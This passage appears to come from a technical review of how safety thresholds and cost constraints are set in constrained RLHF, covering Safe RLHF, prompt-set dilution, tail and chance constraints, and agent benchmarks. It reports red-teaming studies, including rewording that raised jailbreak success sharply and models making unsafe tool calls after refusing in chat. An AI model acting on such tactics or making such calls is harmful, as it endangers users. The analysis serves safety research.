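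In language models, a threshold of 0 is usually based on the labels. In Dai and colleagues' first round, 0 marked the border between responses that annotators judged harmful and those they judged harmless. HC-RLHF, a 2025 method that adds a statistical test to Safe RLHF, also uses 0. The labels are a better reason for a threshold than most in the table, but the requirement is far weaker than Wagner and colleagues' zero, because negative scores can offset positive ones.

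The accuracy of a label boundary also depends on the model that learns it. Li and colleagues could measure the error because their simulated tasks have known costs. They adapted Safe RLHF's cost model to robots and labelled a run safe if it stayed within the task's limit. A learned cost of 0 therefore corresponded to 20 collisions in Goal, 35 in Push and 40 in Button. The trained robots had average learned costs close to 0, but their true costs were about 27, 42 and 51, 20% to 35% over the limits. Li and colleagues attribute this to a learned cost distribution that is too symmetrical and so underestimates the rare runs in which one accident leads to many more.

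Li and colleagues tried training with a stricter limit than the one they wanted to meet. On the Goal task, they lowered the training limit from 20 to 18, 15 and 10. This reduced the true cost but gave a worse balance between reward and cost than their own method. They add that in real use the true limit would be hidden in people's labels, so a designer wouldn't know how much to lower the training limit.

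*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* sets its threshold to 0 "for simplicity", and Li and colleagues set their learned threshold to 0 "without loss of generality". Requiring an average cost of at most d is the same as subtracting d from every cost and requiring an average of at most 0. But if a researcher writes 0 in the formula and uses a ready-made cost model without subtracting d, the threshold becomes that model's label boundary, whether or not anyone meant to choose it.

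### Safe RLHF's move from 0 to −3

Dai and colleagues trained their chatbot in three rounds. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original chatbot's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. The evaluation set combined prompts written for the 14 harm categories, prompts from public datasets that the team had kept out of training, and a tenth of the prompts from each round of red-teaming, in which researchers try to provoke harmful answers.

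The final model was also more helpful. Human evaluators compared the models' answers in pairs, and Dai and colleagues converted the results into Elo ratings. The final model gained 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons with the original. None of the seven fixed penalty weights the team tried balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well.

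This is good evidence that the whole procedure works, but very weak evidence about whether −3 was a good threshold, because Dai and colleagues changed so much else between rounds.

| Setting | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting multiplier | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Multiplier step size | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Weight on imitating the original training examples | 8 | 2 | 1 |
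| Red-team prompts | 0 | 464 | 636 |
| Share of prompts classed as safety-related and unsolved | 66% | 31% | 17% |

They also trained a new cost model each time. Any of these changes could have contributed to the fall in harmful responses. The last row, calculated from the paper's prompt counts, also suggests that −3 may not have been equally strict in rounds two and three, because an average of −3 is easier to reach when fewer prompts still lead to harmful responses.

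Dai and colleagues describe d as a way to control the probability of harmful responses, but they don't explain why they moved it to −3. One plausible reason is that a threshold of 0 no longer constrained training. The chatbot's costs had shifted well towards the safe side after the first round. If their average was already below 0, keeping the threshold there would have let the multiplier fall, and training could then have increased helpfulness at the expense of safety. Dai and colleagues may also have wanted a margin for errors in the cost model, of the kind Li and colleagues later measured. Both reasons would justify a threshold below 0, but they don't explain the choice of −3 over −2 or −5.

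The team may also have tuned the number by looking at results, though they don't say whether they did. They chose among versions of the model from different points in a training run, using human evaluation on a small test set and scores from a combined reward and cost model. They also say that Safe RLHF allows "a subjective adjustment during training" to balance helpfulness and harmlessness. If they picked −3 this way, the threshold reflects the balance that looked best to them on a plot of the two goals. That can be a sensible way to choose a threshold, but it can't then serve as an independent standard for judging the training results, because it was based on them.

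The final harm rate of 2.45% doesn't show that the number was well chosen either. It lies between 1.7% and 4.7%, the two probabilities of harm worked out earlier for a score of −3, but this may be a coincidence, because the rate comes from human labels on a different set of prompts and real scores vary widely around their average.

The comparison with penalty weights has a similar gap, because Dai and colleagues don't state which round or threshold its Safe RLHF model came from, and they report no runs that differ only in the threshold. The comparison therefore shows a range of trade-offs for penalties but only one result for the constraint. Training the same model with thresholds of 0, −1, −3 and −5 would have shown how much helpfulness the model lost for each extra unit of safety, and whether the results at −3 stood out from the others.

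Without such a test, −3 may already be becoming a default, as 25 did. Li and colleagues used Dai and colleagues' data and code to train a much smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B. They state no threshold for this experiment, only the general 0 in their formulation. The average cost was −2.97 for Safe RLHF and −3.03 for their own method, compared with −0.57 for training on reward alone. One would expect these results if they had left the code's threshold at −3.

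## The dataset on which the constraint is checked

A threshold of −3 limits the cost model's average score over a set of prompts, so the same language model can meet the threshold on one set and exceed it on another. A researcher who uses the threshold of Dai and colleagues with different prompts is therefore imposing a different constraint.

### Dilution by harmless prompts

Suppose that a set mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones, and that answers to the harmless ones always score −4. If s is the share of harmless prompts and h is the average cost on the harmful ones, a limit of d on the overall average means that

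h ≤ (d + 4s) / (1 − s)

With d = 0, answers to the harmful prompts can average at most +1 if 20% of the prompts are harmless, and at most +16 if 80% are. Annotators would almost certainly call even a +4 answer harmful, so a limit of +16 lets the model comply with practically every harmful request.

Public prompt sets do differ this much. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a study of classifiers that detect malicious prompts, reports that such prompts make up 100% of AdvBench and HarmBench, two popular collections of harmful requests, but 30.3% of SafeGuard and 0% of 10k Prompts. Under the assumptions above, a limit of 0 keeps the average on malicious prompts at or below 0 in AdvBench but lets it reach +9.2 in SafeGuard, and every model passes on 10k Prompts.

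Dai and colleagues changed their mix of prompts between rounds. In the table below, "easy" prompts are those unrelated to safety plus the safety-related ones they classed as solved. The last two columns are based on an assumed score of −4 for answers to easy prompts.

| Round | Share of easy prompts | Threshold | Highest average allowed on the other prompts | The same, had the threshold stayed at 0 |
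|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 0 | +2.1 | +2.1 |
| 2 | 60% | −3 | −1.5 | +6.0 |
| 3 | 72% | −3 | −0.5 | +10.1 |

This suggests another possible reason for the move to −3. With so many more easy prompts, a threshold of 0 would have become much looser on the hard ones. But the result depends heavily on the score assumed for the easy prompts. If they score −6, the limit on the hard prompts rises from +3.1 in round one to +4.6 in round three, so the constraint became looser despite the stricter threshold. Both cases can produce the same pooled average.

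Dilution also affects harm scores that are probabilities. If harmless prompts score 0 and make up 80% of the set, a 5% limit on average harm allows harmful answers to a quarter of the harmful prompts. If only one request in a hundred is harmful, a model that complies with every harmful request still averages 1%, well under the limit. A limit on a single average is therefore weakest on a set that resembles everyday use, where most requests are harmless.

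### Where the prompts come from

Much of the data in this field goes back to one project at the AI company Anthropic. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) paid 324 crowdworkers in the United States to hold open-ended conversations with chatbots and "make the AI behave badly". The researchers collected 38,961 attacks, about 80% of them from roughly 50 workers. Workers earned a fixed amount for every five conversations, and some saved time by reusing a template that asked for insults starting with a given letter.

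Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge gaps in their data. Nobody asked the models for malicious code, although the models had trained partly on code. In its own informal tests, the team found role-play attacks that are missing from the released data. Child abuse, self-harm, human trafficking and terrorism were among the less common topics in the sample they tagged. Some workers asked for instructions for making bombs or methamphetamine, but the team didn't know whether those workers could tell a working recipe from a useless one.

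Ji and colleagues took most of the BeaverTails prompts from this collection. They kept only the first question of each conversation, which removed the follow-up pressure. The prompts average 13.6 words, and Alpaca-7B generated the answers. The team acknowledges that child abuse and animal abuse are underrepresented and that its annotators, all proficient in English, had similar cultural backgrounds.

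Language models also wrote most of the prompts in *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), the successor to BeaverTails. Alpaca3-70B generated 63.6% of its 44,600 prompts, and WizardLM-30B-Uncensored, a model without the usual safety training, generated 14.0%. The researchers wrote guidelines and examples for each of 19 harm categories and asked for prompts at three levels of severity. This is a sensible way to fill categories with few prompts, and it added cybercrime and copyright. But the list has no separate heading for misinformation, self-harm or child abuse, all of which BeaverTails had, and model-written prompts may differ from the harmful requests people send.

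These datasets are largely in English, and the oldest prompts were written for chatbots that could only talk. Newer collections fill some of the gaps. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) contains 1,554 prompts and separates requests to write a keylogger, which secretly records typing, from requests to explain how one works. Participant recruitment has broadened more slowly. *STAR* (2024), another red-teaming project, also recruited only US residents, for logistical reasons.

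A larger prompt set doesn't always cover more harms. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, found that over 45% of AdvBench's 520 prompts are near-copies of others in the set, so an average over AdvBench counts some requests many times. They also found that AdvBench and HarmBench rely on openly criminal wording that real attackers would avoid. When they removed this wording but kept the intent, the average rate of successful attacks on ten models rose from 3.86% to 87.54% on AdvBench. The rewriting changed more than vocabulary, so wording alone may not explain the whole rise. Still, meeting a 5% limit on the original prompts gives little protection against the rewritten ones.

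### One family of data in several roles

Dai and colleagues used the same prompts to collect the cost model's training data and to train the chatbot under the constraint. They therefore checked the constraint on prompts for which the cost model had already seen labelled answers, where its scores are likely to be most accurate. Keeping the public evaluation prompts out of training guarded against memorised answers, but those prompts still came from similar sources.

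In BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues used the same cost model to train a chatbot and to plot how much safer it had become. They also had GPT-4 compare the new chatbot with the original, and it preferred the new one on harmlessness 82.57% of the time, so the evidence of improvement doesn't come from the cost model alone. Ji, Hong and colleagues used their reward and cost models to grade other developers' chatbots. Human grades broadly matched the models' grades, even for chatbots that had not supplied training data, and a cost of zero fell close to the line humans drew between safe and unsafe answers. This is encouraging evidence that the models can grade unfamiliar answers, though weaker evidence that they can do so for unfamiliar prompts.

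*Representation Noising* (2024) used the same 18,106 BeaverTails samples to defend a model against harmful fine-tuning and then to attack it. This makes it hard to tell whether the defended model resists harmful training in general or only training on those examples.

### A bound on what the proxy data can guarantee

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) describe the problem of mismatched data mathematically in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*. They imagine a developer who wants to train a safe model for a new task but can't obtain the data that made it safe. The developer uses a proxy dataset instead and requires the model's safety loss on it to stay at or below a threshold, ε₁. The loss is the average of −log P, where P is the probability the model gives to the dataset's approved answer, so it measures imitation of approved answers rather than harm.

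Their theorems cover a penalised version of this problem, in which training minimises the task loss plus λ times the safety loss on the proxy data. Here λ is a fixed weight. They define lost safety as the amount by which the model's loss on the original safety data exceeds the lowest possible loss. The first theorem has the form:

lost safety ≤ A/λ + B · (mismatch in prompts) + C · (mismatch in answers)

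where A, B and C are constants. The mismatch in prompts is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two datasets give to any group of prompts. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. The mismatch in answers combines the same distance with a second measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The proof splits lost safety into three parts:

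- The model's loss on the original data minus its loss on the proxy data, which is small if the datasets are similar.
- The model's loss on the proxy data minus the lowest possible loss there. Training accepts this excess only in return for a lower task loss. The possible gain on the task is bounded, so the excess is at most a constant divided by λ.
- The lowest possible loss on the proxy data minus the lowest possible loss on the original data, which again depends on how similar they are.

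Raising λ shrinks only the A/λ term, so weighting the proxy data more heavily in training cannot improve the guarantee beyond the limit set by the mismatch. A mismatched proxy might still work well in practice, because the theorem gives only an upper limit on the loss of safety.

The second theorem bounds lost capability, which is the corresponding excess loss on the new task. The bound is λ times a sum over the prompts that appear in both the proxy data and the task data. A shared prompt adds more to the sum when it is more common in the proxy data and when the two sets of answers to it disagree more. For example, if a safety dataset contains a refusal to explain how to kill a process and a programming dataset contains the explanation, the model can't match both.

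Taken literally, this theorem implies that a model loses no capability if the two datasets share no prompts, even with a very large λ. The proof assumes a model flexible enough to learn the right answer for each prompt separately, whereas training a real network on one prompt also changes its answers to similar prompts. Under the theorem, a constraint reduces capability least when its prompts look nothing like those the finished model will receive, but such a constraint may also protect the least.

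Chen and colleagues tested the theorems on Llama-2-7B. They first trained it on Orca, a collection of general instructions with answers by GPT-4, and treated Orca as the original safety data. They then compared three proxy datasets. At every positive penalty weight they tried, the model lost the least safety with Orca itself, more with Alpaca-GPT-4 and the most with Alpaca. The two Alpaca datasets contain the same prompts, but GPT-4 wrote the answers in Alpaca-GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model wrote those in Alpaca, so the difference in lost safety between them is good evidence that a mismatch in answers matters.

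The evidence on overlap is weaker. Capability loss was smallest when the new task was editing code, which has little in common with Orca's general text, and larger when the task data was Alpaca. But code editing differs from Alpaca's general instructions in many ways besides how much it overlaps with Orca.

This work has important limits when applied to safety thresholds, because its theorems concern the penalty weight λ, and the same λ can lead to different safety losses on different tasks. However, the proof is easy to adapt to thresholds. If the model's proxy loss is at most ε₁, the second part of the split is at most ε₁ minus the lowest possible proxy loss, and the mismatch terms do not change.

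A similar bound holds for a harm score between 0 and 1. If a model's average harm on the test prompts is within the limit d, its average harm in use is at most d plus the total variation distance between the distributions of test and real prompts. With a limit of 0.05 and a distance of 0.3, this guarantees only that average harm is at most 0.35.

The experiments are also limited because Orca isn't safety data. Its prompts cover tasks such as summarization and reasoning, so the experiments measure how well a model keeps imitating GPT-4, not how often it helps someone do harm. Refusals tend to resemble one another more than summaries do, so with real safety data a mismatch in prompts might matter more than a mismatch in answers.

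Chen and colleagues also analyse a method that limits how far the model's weights can move from their original values and needs no proxy data. In their experiments, it preserved safety well but gave up more capability. Its guarantee depends on how quickly the original safety loss changes as the weights move, which a developer can't measure directly without the original data.

### How far measured safety carries over

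Recent studies mostly test whether different datasets rank models in the same order. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Rankings often correlated only weakly between benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) found much the same with 26 small models. Their rankings varied substantially across three large safety suites but were steadier on two sets with shorter, simpler prompts.

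Weak correlations don't prove that any of these benchmarks is bad, because two datasets under the same label may cover different harms, and models of similar safety can easily swap ranks. The level of harm, which a threshold limits, can also change while the ranking stays the same. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) kept the answers fixed and varied only the judge's instructions. The order of six models stayed mostly the same, but the measured harm rate on copyright prompts moved by 39.6 percentage points.

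Desai and colleagues left out benchmarks in non-Latin scripts and those with more than one turn, so their results can't show how safety carries over to other languages or longer conversations. Safe RLHF also trained only on single exchanges. Ganguli and colleagues had already found that a prompt telling a model to be helpful, honest and harmless made no discernible difference when people could talk to the model and adapt their attacks. In earlier work from the same company, the prompt had made the model much less toxic on a fixed set of prompts.

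The most direct evidence concerns agents, which are systems that act through software tools. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 384 harmful requests in matched versions, one for ordinary chat and others for a model with tools in finance, healthcare, education or law. They used fixed rules to flag unsafe tool calls, such as a trade without the required approval. The table gives results for the tool version without added pressure.

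| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools | Unsafe call after a chat refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 29% | 23% |
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 54% | 52% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 11% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 17% | 13% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 35% | 29% |

The last column counts only the requests the model had refused in chat. Qwen almost tied for the most refusals in chat but made the most unsafe calls with tools, so a limit checked on chat would have favoured the wrong model. Command R's low rate is also misleading, because it called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe.

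The matched prompts share an intent but not their exact wording, so the gap can't be attributed to tools alone. The models tested are also open models well behind the current frontier. Adding safety reminders to the surrounding instructions cut Gemma's rate of unsafe calls after a chat refusal from 25% to 3%, but Qwen's only from 63% to 39%. A test set therefore has to include the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives in use.

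Safety rankings also vary between agent benchmarks. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compared twelve models on four benchmarks and found almost no agreement between the rankings. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm, which tests how models respond to harmful tasks, and the safest on AgentDojo, which tests resistance to malicious instructions hidden in data. Both results can be right because the two benchmarks test different skills.

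*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) gives another reason to be cautious about such comparisons. Across seven models, safety on AgentHarm seemed to come at the expense of recognising harmless behaviour on another benchmark (correlation −0.64), but the correlation was +0.02 when 18 models were included. The median correlation between the three benchmarks the paper compared was still only 0.22.

### What a representative set would need

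A developer first has to decide what the dataset should represent, because everyday traffic and deliberate attacks contain very different shares of harmful requests. In a single average over both, safe answers to easy prompts can offset harmful answers to hard ones. The simplest remedy is to set a separate limit for answers to harmful prompts and report what share of the dataset those prompts make up. Harmless prompts still belong in training, where they teach the model to be useful and reveal over-refusal, but safe answers to them need not offset harmful answers.

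The harmful part of the dataset has to cover the languages, conversation lengths, system prompts and tools involved in the model's actual use. Sampling by type and severity, as Ji, Hong and colleagues did when generating prompts, would keep rare but serious harms represented alongside common ones such as insults. For agents, harmless tasks need to be chosen with the same care. *AgentBoundary* (2026) provides 2,787 families of tasks that test whether an agent finishes authorised work and stops harmful actions. None of the systems tested was consistently good at both.

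The prompts also need to be new to the chatbot and the cost model, ideally from writers who did not work on the training data. Near-identical prompts should count as one. People should label a sample of the answers, because a cost model that works on BeaverTails may misjudge a tool call or a request in another language. Since attackers change their wording when a model learns to refuse it, the developer has to keep collecting prompts after release and rechecking the limit.

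## Averages, tails and limits on single responses

A separate limit for harmful prompts keeps easy questions from diluting the average, but safe answers to harmful prompts can still offset harmful ones. Suppose 90% of a model's answers to these prompts score −2 and 10% score +15. The average is 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × 15 = −0.3, so the model meets a limit of 0, although annotators would almost certainly call one answer in ten harmful.

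Dai and colleagues started from the condition that every response have a cost of at most 0. That would have ruled this model out, but it was too hard to train for. Other researchers have since tried requirements between that condition and a limit on the average, or have gone back to limiting every case. Each of these approaches adds numbers that someone has to choose.

### How very safe answers pay for harmful ones

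If safe answers score −a and harmful ones score +b, a limit of 0 on the average score allows up to a/(a + b) of answers to be harmful. With scores of −2 and +15, that is 12%. If training then lowers the score of safe answers from −2 to −6, perhaps by making refusals more emphatic, the permitted share rises to 29%.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. To see it in training, they picked prompts on which Alpaca-7B's average cost was already below 0, even though nearly half of its responses were unsafe. After training with a limit on average cost, about a third of the responses in each batch were still unsafe. With their own method, rectified policy optimization, only a few were.

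Costs that can't be negative make the problem smaller. Markov's inequality then limits how many responses can reach any level t:

P(C ≥ t) ≤ E[C] / t

Here C is the cost of a randomly chosen response. If a classifier scores harm from 0 to 1 and the average is at most 0.05, no more than 10% of responses can score 0.5 or above. In Safety Gym, a limit of 25 means at most a quarter of runs can include 100 or more unsafe steps.

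A similar bound holds if scores can be negative but never fall below a floor −m. The share of responses scoring t or higher is then at most (d + m)/(t + m). With a floor of −10 and a limit of 0, up to two thirds of responses can score +5. Safe RLHF's cost model has no floor, so its threshold alone does not limit the share of harmful responses.

### The alternatives

In the table, a fraction u of responses have a cost at or below Q(u), so Q(0.95) separates the worst 5% of responses from the rest.

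| Requirement | Formula | What it controls | Numbers to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | E[C] ≤ d | the mean score | d |
| Chance constraint | P(C > t) ≤ δ | how often responses exceed a tolerated level | t and δ |
| Conditional value at risk | average of Q(u) over the worst share q ≤ d | how bad the worst responses are on average | q and d |
| Rectified penalty | maximise E[R] − λE[max(C, 0)] | the total excess above the border of harm | the border and the largest λ |
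| Dominance | Q_new(u) ≤ Q_ref(u) for every u | the whole range of costs, compared with a reference model | the reference model, plus a margin and weights in practice |
| Pointwise constraint | C ≤ c in every case | each case separately | c, plus a cap on the multipliers in practice |

### Limits on frequency and on the tail

*Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) presents training algorithms for chance constraints and for conditional value at risk, both applied to an agent's total cost over a run. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) applies chance constraints to fine-tuning language models.

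A chance constraint with t = 0 and δ = 5% rejects the model in the opening example, because 10% of its answers score above 0, however safe the rest are. The multiplier method still works for this constraint, with δ as the threshold, if every response scoring above t gets a cost of 1 and every other response a cost of 0. The average cost is then the share of responses above t.

However, a chance constraint ignores how severe each violation is. A response slightly over the harm threshold counts as much as one far over it, so a model could meet a 1% limit whether a hundred of its ten thousand answers were mild insults or bomb recipes.

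Conditional value at risk takes severity into account by averaging the cost of the responses whose cost exceeds the value at risk. *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines value at risk as the smallest cost z for which P(C ≤ z) is at least α. Keeping value at risk below t is the same as imposing a chance constraint with δ = 1 − α.

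In the opening example, the worst 5% of answers average +15, but the worst 20% average +6.5 because half of them score −2. A designer who looked at the worst 85% would get an average of 0 and pass the model. The tail share q therefore matters as much as the limit d. Papers also define α in opposite ways. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) uses α for the share of worst responses, so its 0.05 corresponds to 0.95 in the definition above.

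A tail average also depends on the least reliable part of a learned harm scale. Safe RLHF's highest scores may not be comparable across prompts, and an average of the worst 5% combines those scores. A chance constraint at 0 uses only the sign of each score, but a cost model that gets 5% of signs wrong still can't reliably check a limit of 1%.

### Penalising each harmful response

Peng and colleagues replace each negative cost with 0 before averaging, which they call rectification. In the opening example, the rectified average is 0.1 × 15 = 1.5, well above 0. During training, every response contributes its reward, but only harmful ones incur a penalty.

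*Certifiable Safe RLHF* also rectifies, but after averaging, so its penalty is λ · max(0, E[C] − d). In the same example this penalty is 0, because the average is already below the limit. The paper argues that enforcing safety on every sample would make training brittle, since the worst violation would dominate it.

The three-answer example from earlier shows an advantage of rectifying first. With an ordinary penalty, any weight λ above 2/3 makes the model prefer refusal to partial help, because refusal gets credit for its score of −4. With a rectified penalty, the totals are 0 for refusal, 2 for partial help and 3 − 5λ for harmful compliance, so partial help is best for every λ above 0.2.

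Peng and colleagues compared their method with Safe RLHF on two small models. They took the safety scores in the table from the same cost model they had used in training, so they also had GPT-4o judge safety, mostly on different prompts.

| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Safe (cost model) | Safe (GPT-4o) | Change in average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
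| Alpaca-7B | Rectified | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Rectified | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

The third row clearly shows compensation, with 23% of responses unsafe even though the average cost is almost seven points below the limit of 0. The Llama comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rectification, although Peng and colleagues suggest it does, because the two runs used different learning rates and ended with very different average costs. A stricter limit on the average might have closed some of the gap. The Alpaca rows are stronger evidence because their average costs are close, yet the rectified model gave fewer than half as many unsafe responses, 3.9% compared with 9.4%.

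Multiplier methods usually rely on Slater's condition, which requires some policy to satisfy the constraint with room to spare. No policy can do this under Peng and colleagues' method, because a rectified average can't go below 0. Unlike an ordinary multiplier, the penalty weight in their method therefore never falls. It rises for as long as any response is unsafe, until it reaches a cap, which they set at 15 for Alpaca and 80 for Llama. After that, the penalty is fixed, and the size of the cap partly determines how many unsafe responses remain.

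### Comparing whole distributions

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) starts from a demanding standard called first-order stochastic dominance, under which the new model should be at least as safe as a reference model at every point in the distribution of responses. For example, its median response should be no more harmful than the reference model's median, and its worst 1% no more harmful than the reference model's worst 1%.

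That condition is hard to train for, so their method, RAD, uses a substitute:

∫ w(u) · max(Q_ref(u) − Q_new(u), 0) du ≥ κ

The integral adds up the weighted improvements over the reference model, and the constraint requires the total to be at least κ. The weights w(u) determine which parts of the distribution count most. Equal weights treat all responses alike, while putting the weight on the top few percent focuses the constraint on the tail, as conditional value at risk does.

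The substitute is much weaker than dominance because it counts improvements but ignores deterioration. Suppose that 90% of the reference model's answers score −2 and 10% score +2, while the new model's answers score −14 and +15 in the same proportions. With equal weights, the improvement is 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, so the new model passes at κ = 10 even though its harmful answers have become far worse. Every model that lowers the average cost by κ passes the equal-weight version, which is therefore no stricter than a limit on the average. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee requires the deterioration to vanish, and report that it typically approaches zero as training converges.

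They tested RAD on Qwen2.5-3B with κ = 10. The starting model's average cost was about 0, so they gave Safe RLHF a threshold of −10 for comparison. According to the cost model, 55% of the starting model's responses were safe, compared with 93% after Safe RLHF. RAD reached 92% with equal weights and 97% with weights for conditional value at risk. Weights concentrated around a single quantile, which imitate value at risk, gave RAD's lowest result, 88%, and their results varied widely between training runs.

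The tail-weighted model also had a higher average cost than the Safe RLHF model, although more of its responses were safe, so the two models would rank in opposite orders on these measures. But the tail-weighted model won fewer comparisons on helpfulness. Some gentler weightings reached 96% safe responses and roughly matched Safe RLHF on helpfulness.

The advantage of tail weighting was less clear on HarmBench, which Chittepu and colleagues kept out of training. GPT-4o-mini preferred the tail-weighted model's response on 29% of prompts and Safe RLHF's on 25%, and judged the rest to be ties. Differences between training runs were larger than that gap.

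### Limits on every case

A 1% chance constraint would let a model fail every time on 1% of prompts, and those prompts might all come from speakers of one language. Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026) object to averages on similar grounds in *Everywhere Learning*. A system can meet each of several requirements on average and still fail at least one of them for every group of users.

An alternative is a pointwise constraint, which applies to every data point that can occur. Each point gets its own multiplier, so training concentrates on the points where the requirement is hardest to meet. In a test on a classification task for AI coding workflows, this method reduced the largest losses.

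Rare cases may determine the answer, and a finite dataset may not contain them. Boero and colleagues illustrate this with a problem in which θ must be as close to 1 as possible without exceeding any value of x that can occur between 0 and 1. The right answer is 0, but someone who sees only a sample will choose the smallest x in it. If all values are equally common, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the sample size, but if values near 0 are extremely rare, it can shrink as slowly as 1/log N. Halving the error then requires squaring the sample size.

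Boero and colleagues respond by capping the multipliers at a number γ. This is equivalent to letting the model break the constraint at any point with a penalty of γ per unit of violation. The cap makes learning easier, and it matters most for points that strongly affect the solution but seldom occur. In a safety application, those points could be the catastrophes that motivated a pointwise constraint. Their definition of successful learning also requires only that the model satisfy the constraint on at least a 1 − ε share of the data, which is again a chance constraint.

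A standard language model that samples its answers gives every possible text some probability, however tiny. Training alone can't bring the probability of a harmful answer to exactly zero, so a strict limit on every response would need something outside the model, such as a filter that blocks answers.

### Spreading an agent's allowance over time

An agent that acts in many steps can also accumulate harm during a run. The usual constraint limits the expected total, so it allows variation between runs as well as within them. A robot limited to an average of 25 unsafe steps per run could have none in half of its runs and 50 in the other half.

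In *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) require the total damage in a run to stay at or below Δ with probability one. They show that an agent needs to remember how much more damage it is allowed. In their example, going left earns a reward but causes one unit of damage, and going right ends the run. The best policy goes left exactly Δ times and then right. An agent without memory can't count its moves. If it has any chance of going left, it will sometimes do so more than Δ times, so its only safe policy is always to go right.

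The remaining allowance is K = Δ minus the damage so far. For each action a in each state s, Castellano and colleagues work out the smallest allowance that is certain to be enough:

k(s, a) = max over possible next states s′ of [damage(s, a, s′) + min over next actions a′ of k(s′, a′)]

Here damage is 1 if the transition can cause damage and 0 if it can't. The agent may take an action only if k is no greater than K. Probabilities don't appear in the formula, so a one-in-a-million chance of damage counts as much as certain damage. This rule suits a machine with a few well-understood failure modes, but it might rule out every action for an agent on the open internet, where almost any action could conceivably cause damage.

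Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, keep the limit on expected cost and allow only actions whose lowest achievable expected future cost fits the remaining allowance. In a predictable environment, the agent can subtract each cost as it occurs. They point out that this fails when chance is involved. Suppose an agent with 10 units left takes an action that leads, with equal probability, to a stretch costing 0 or one costing at least 20. The lowest expected cost is 10, so the action is allowed. But if the agent reaches the costlier stretch, it has 10 units left and needs at least 20, so no permitted action remains. They therefore track a different quantity in environments that involve chance.

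A simpler approach turns the remaining allowance into a limit for each step. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, divides what is left by the number of steps left:

limit for this step = (B − cost so far) / (steps remaining)

Here B is the total allowance. The method lowers the limit further in dense or changing traffic, and replaces any action above the limit with a safer one. In four driving simulations, this cut the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%. The baseline driver had no such protection, so the comparison doesn't show whether a limit based on the remaining allowance works better than a fixed one.

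The even split works for small, graded costs such as driving slightly too close to another car, but it can behave strangely when each unsafe step costs 1. With an allowance of 25 over 1,000 steps, the limit starts at 0.025, which forbids every unsafe step. If the agent incurs no cost, the limit rises to about 1 when 25 steps remain, and the agent may then act unsafely on nearly all of them. Tomashevskiy's guarantee also assumes that an action within the limit always exists, which may not be true for a car that is already too close to the one ahead.

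### The cost of stricter limits

Stricter statistics don't always make a model less useful. Peng and colleagues' rectified models got higher rewards than the Safe RLHF models, while Chittepu and colleagues' tail-weighted model was less helpful. Ruling out harmful compliance reduced reward only slightly in the three-answer example, but the loss could be much larger on prompts without a good partial answer.

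Feasibility is a more serious problem for limits on every case. These limits suit a short list of actions that software can block outright, such as a payment without approval. For free text, it is more realistic to require that only a small share of answers be harmful.

Some of the added numbers are easier to defend than others. People can debate whether one harmful answer in a thousand is acceptable, and set a lower share for weapons than for insults. It's much harder to say why a cap on λ should be 80, or why κ should be 10. A high-confidence test, like the one *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds to Safe RLHF, doesn't help with this choice, because it still uses the average as the statistic and only addresses uncertainty about it.

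Averages remain popular partly because they are convenient. By limiting the average cost, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* reduces the problem to a search for a single multiplier. But its derivation works for any bounded cost, including one that is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. With that cost, the same search would limit the share of harmful answers.

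## Limits on lost safety in fine-tuning and repair

Many developers start with a model that someone else has already made safe and want to adapt it without undoing that work. They usually limit how much safety the model may lose relative to a reference model, typically an earlier version of itself, instead of limiting harm directly.

Fine-tuning means training a model further on a smaller dataset, for instance to make it better at law or programming. Most of the work below uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a compact update to add to some of them.

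### Why fine-tuning weakens safety

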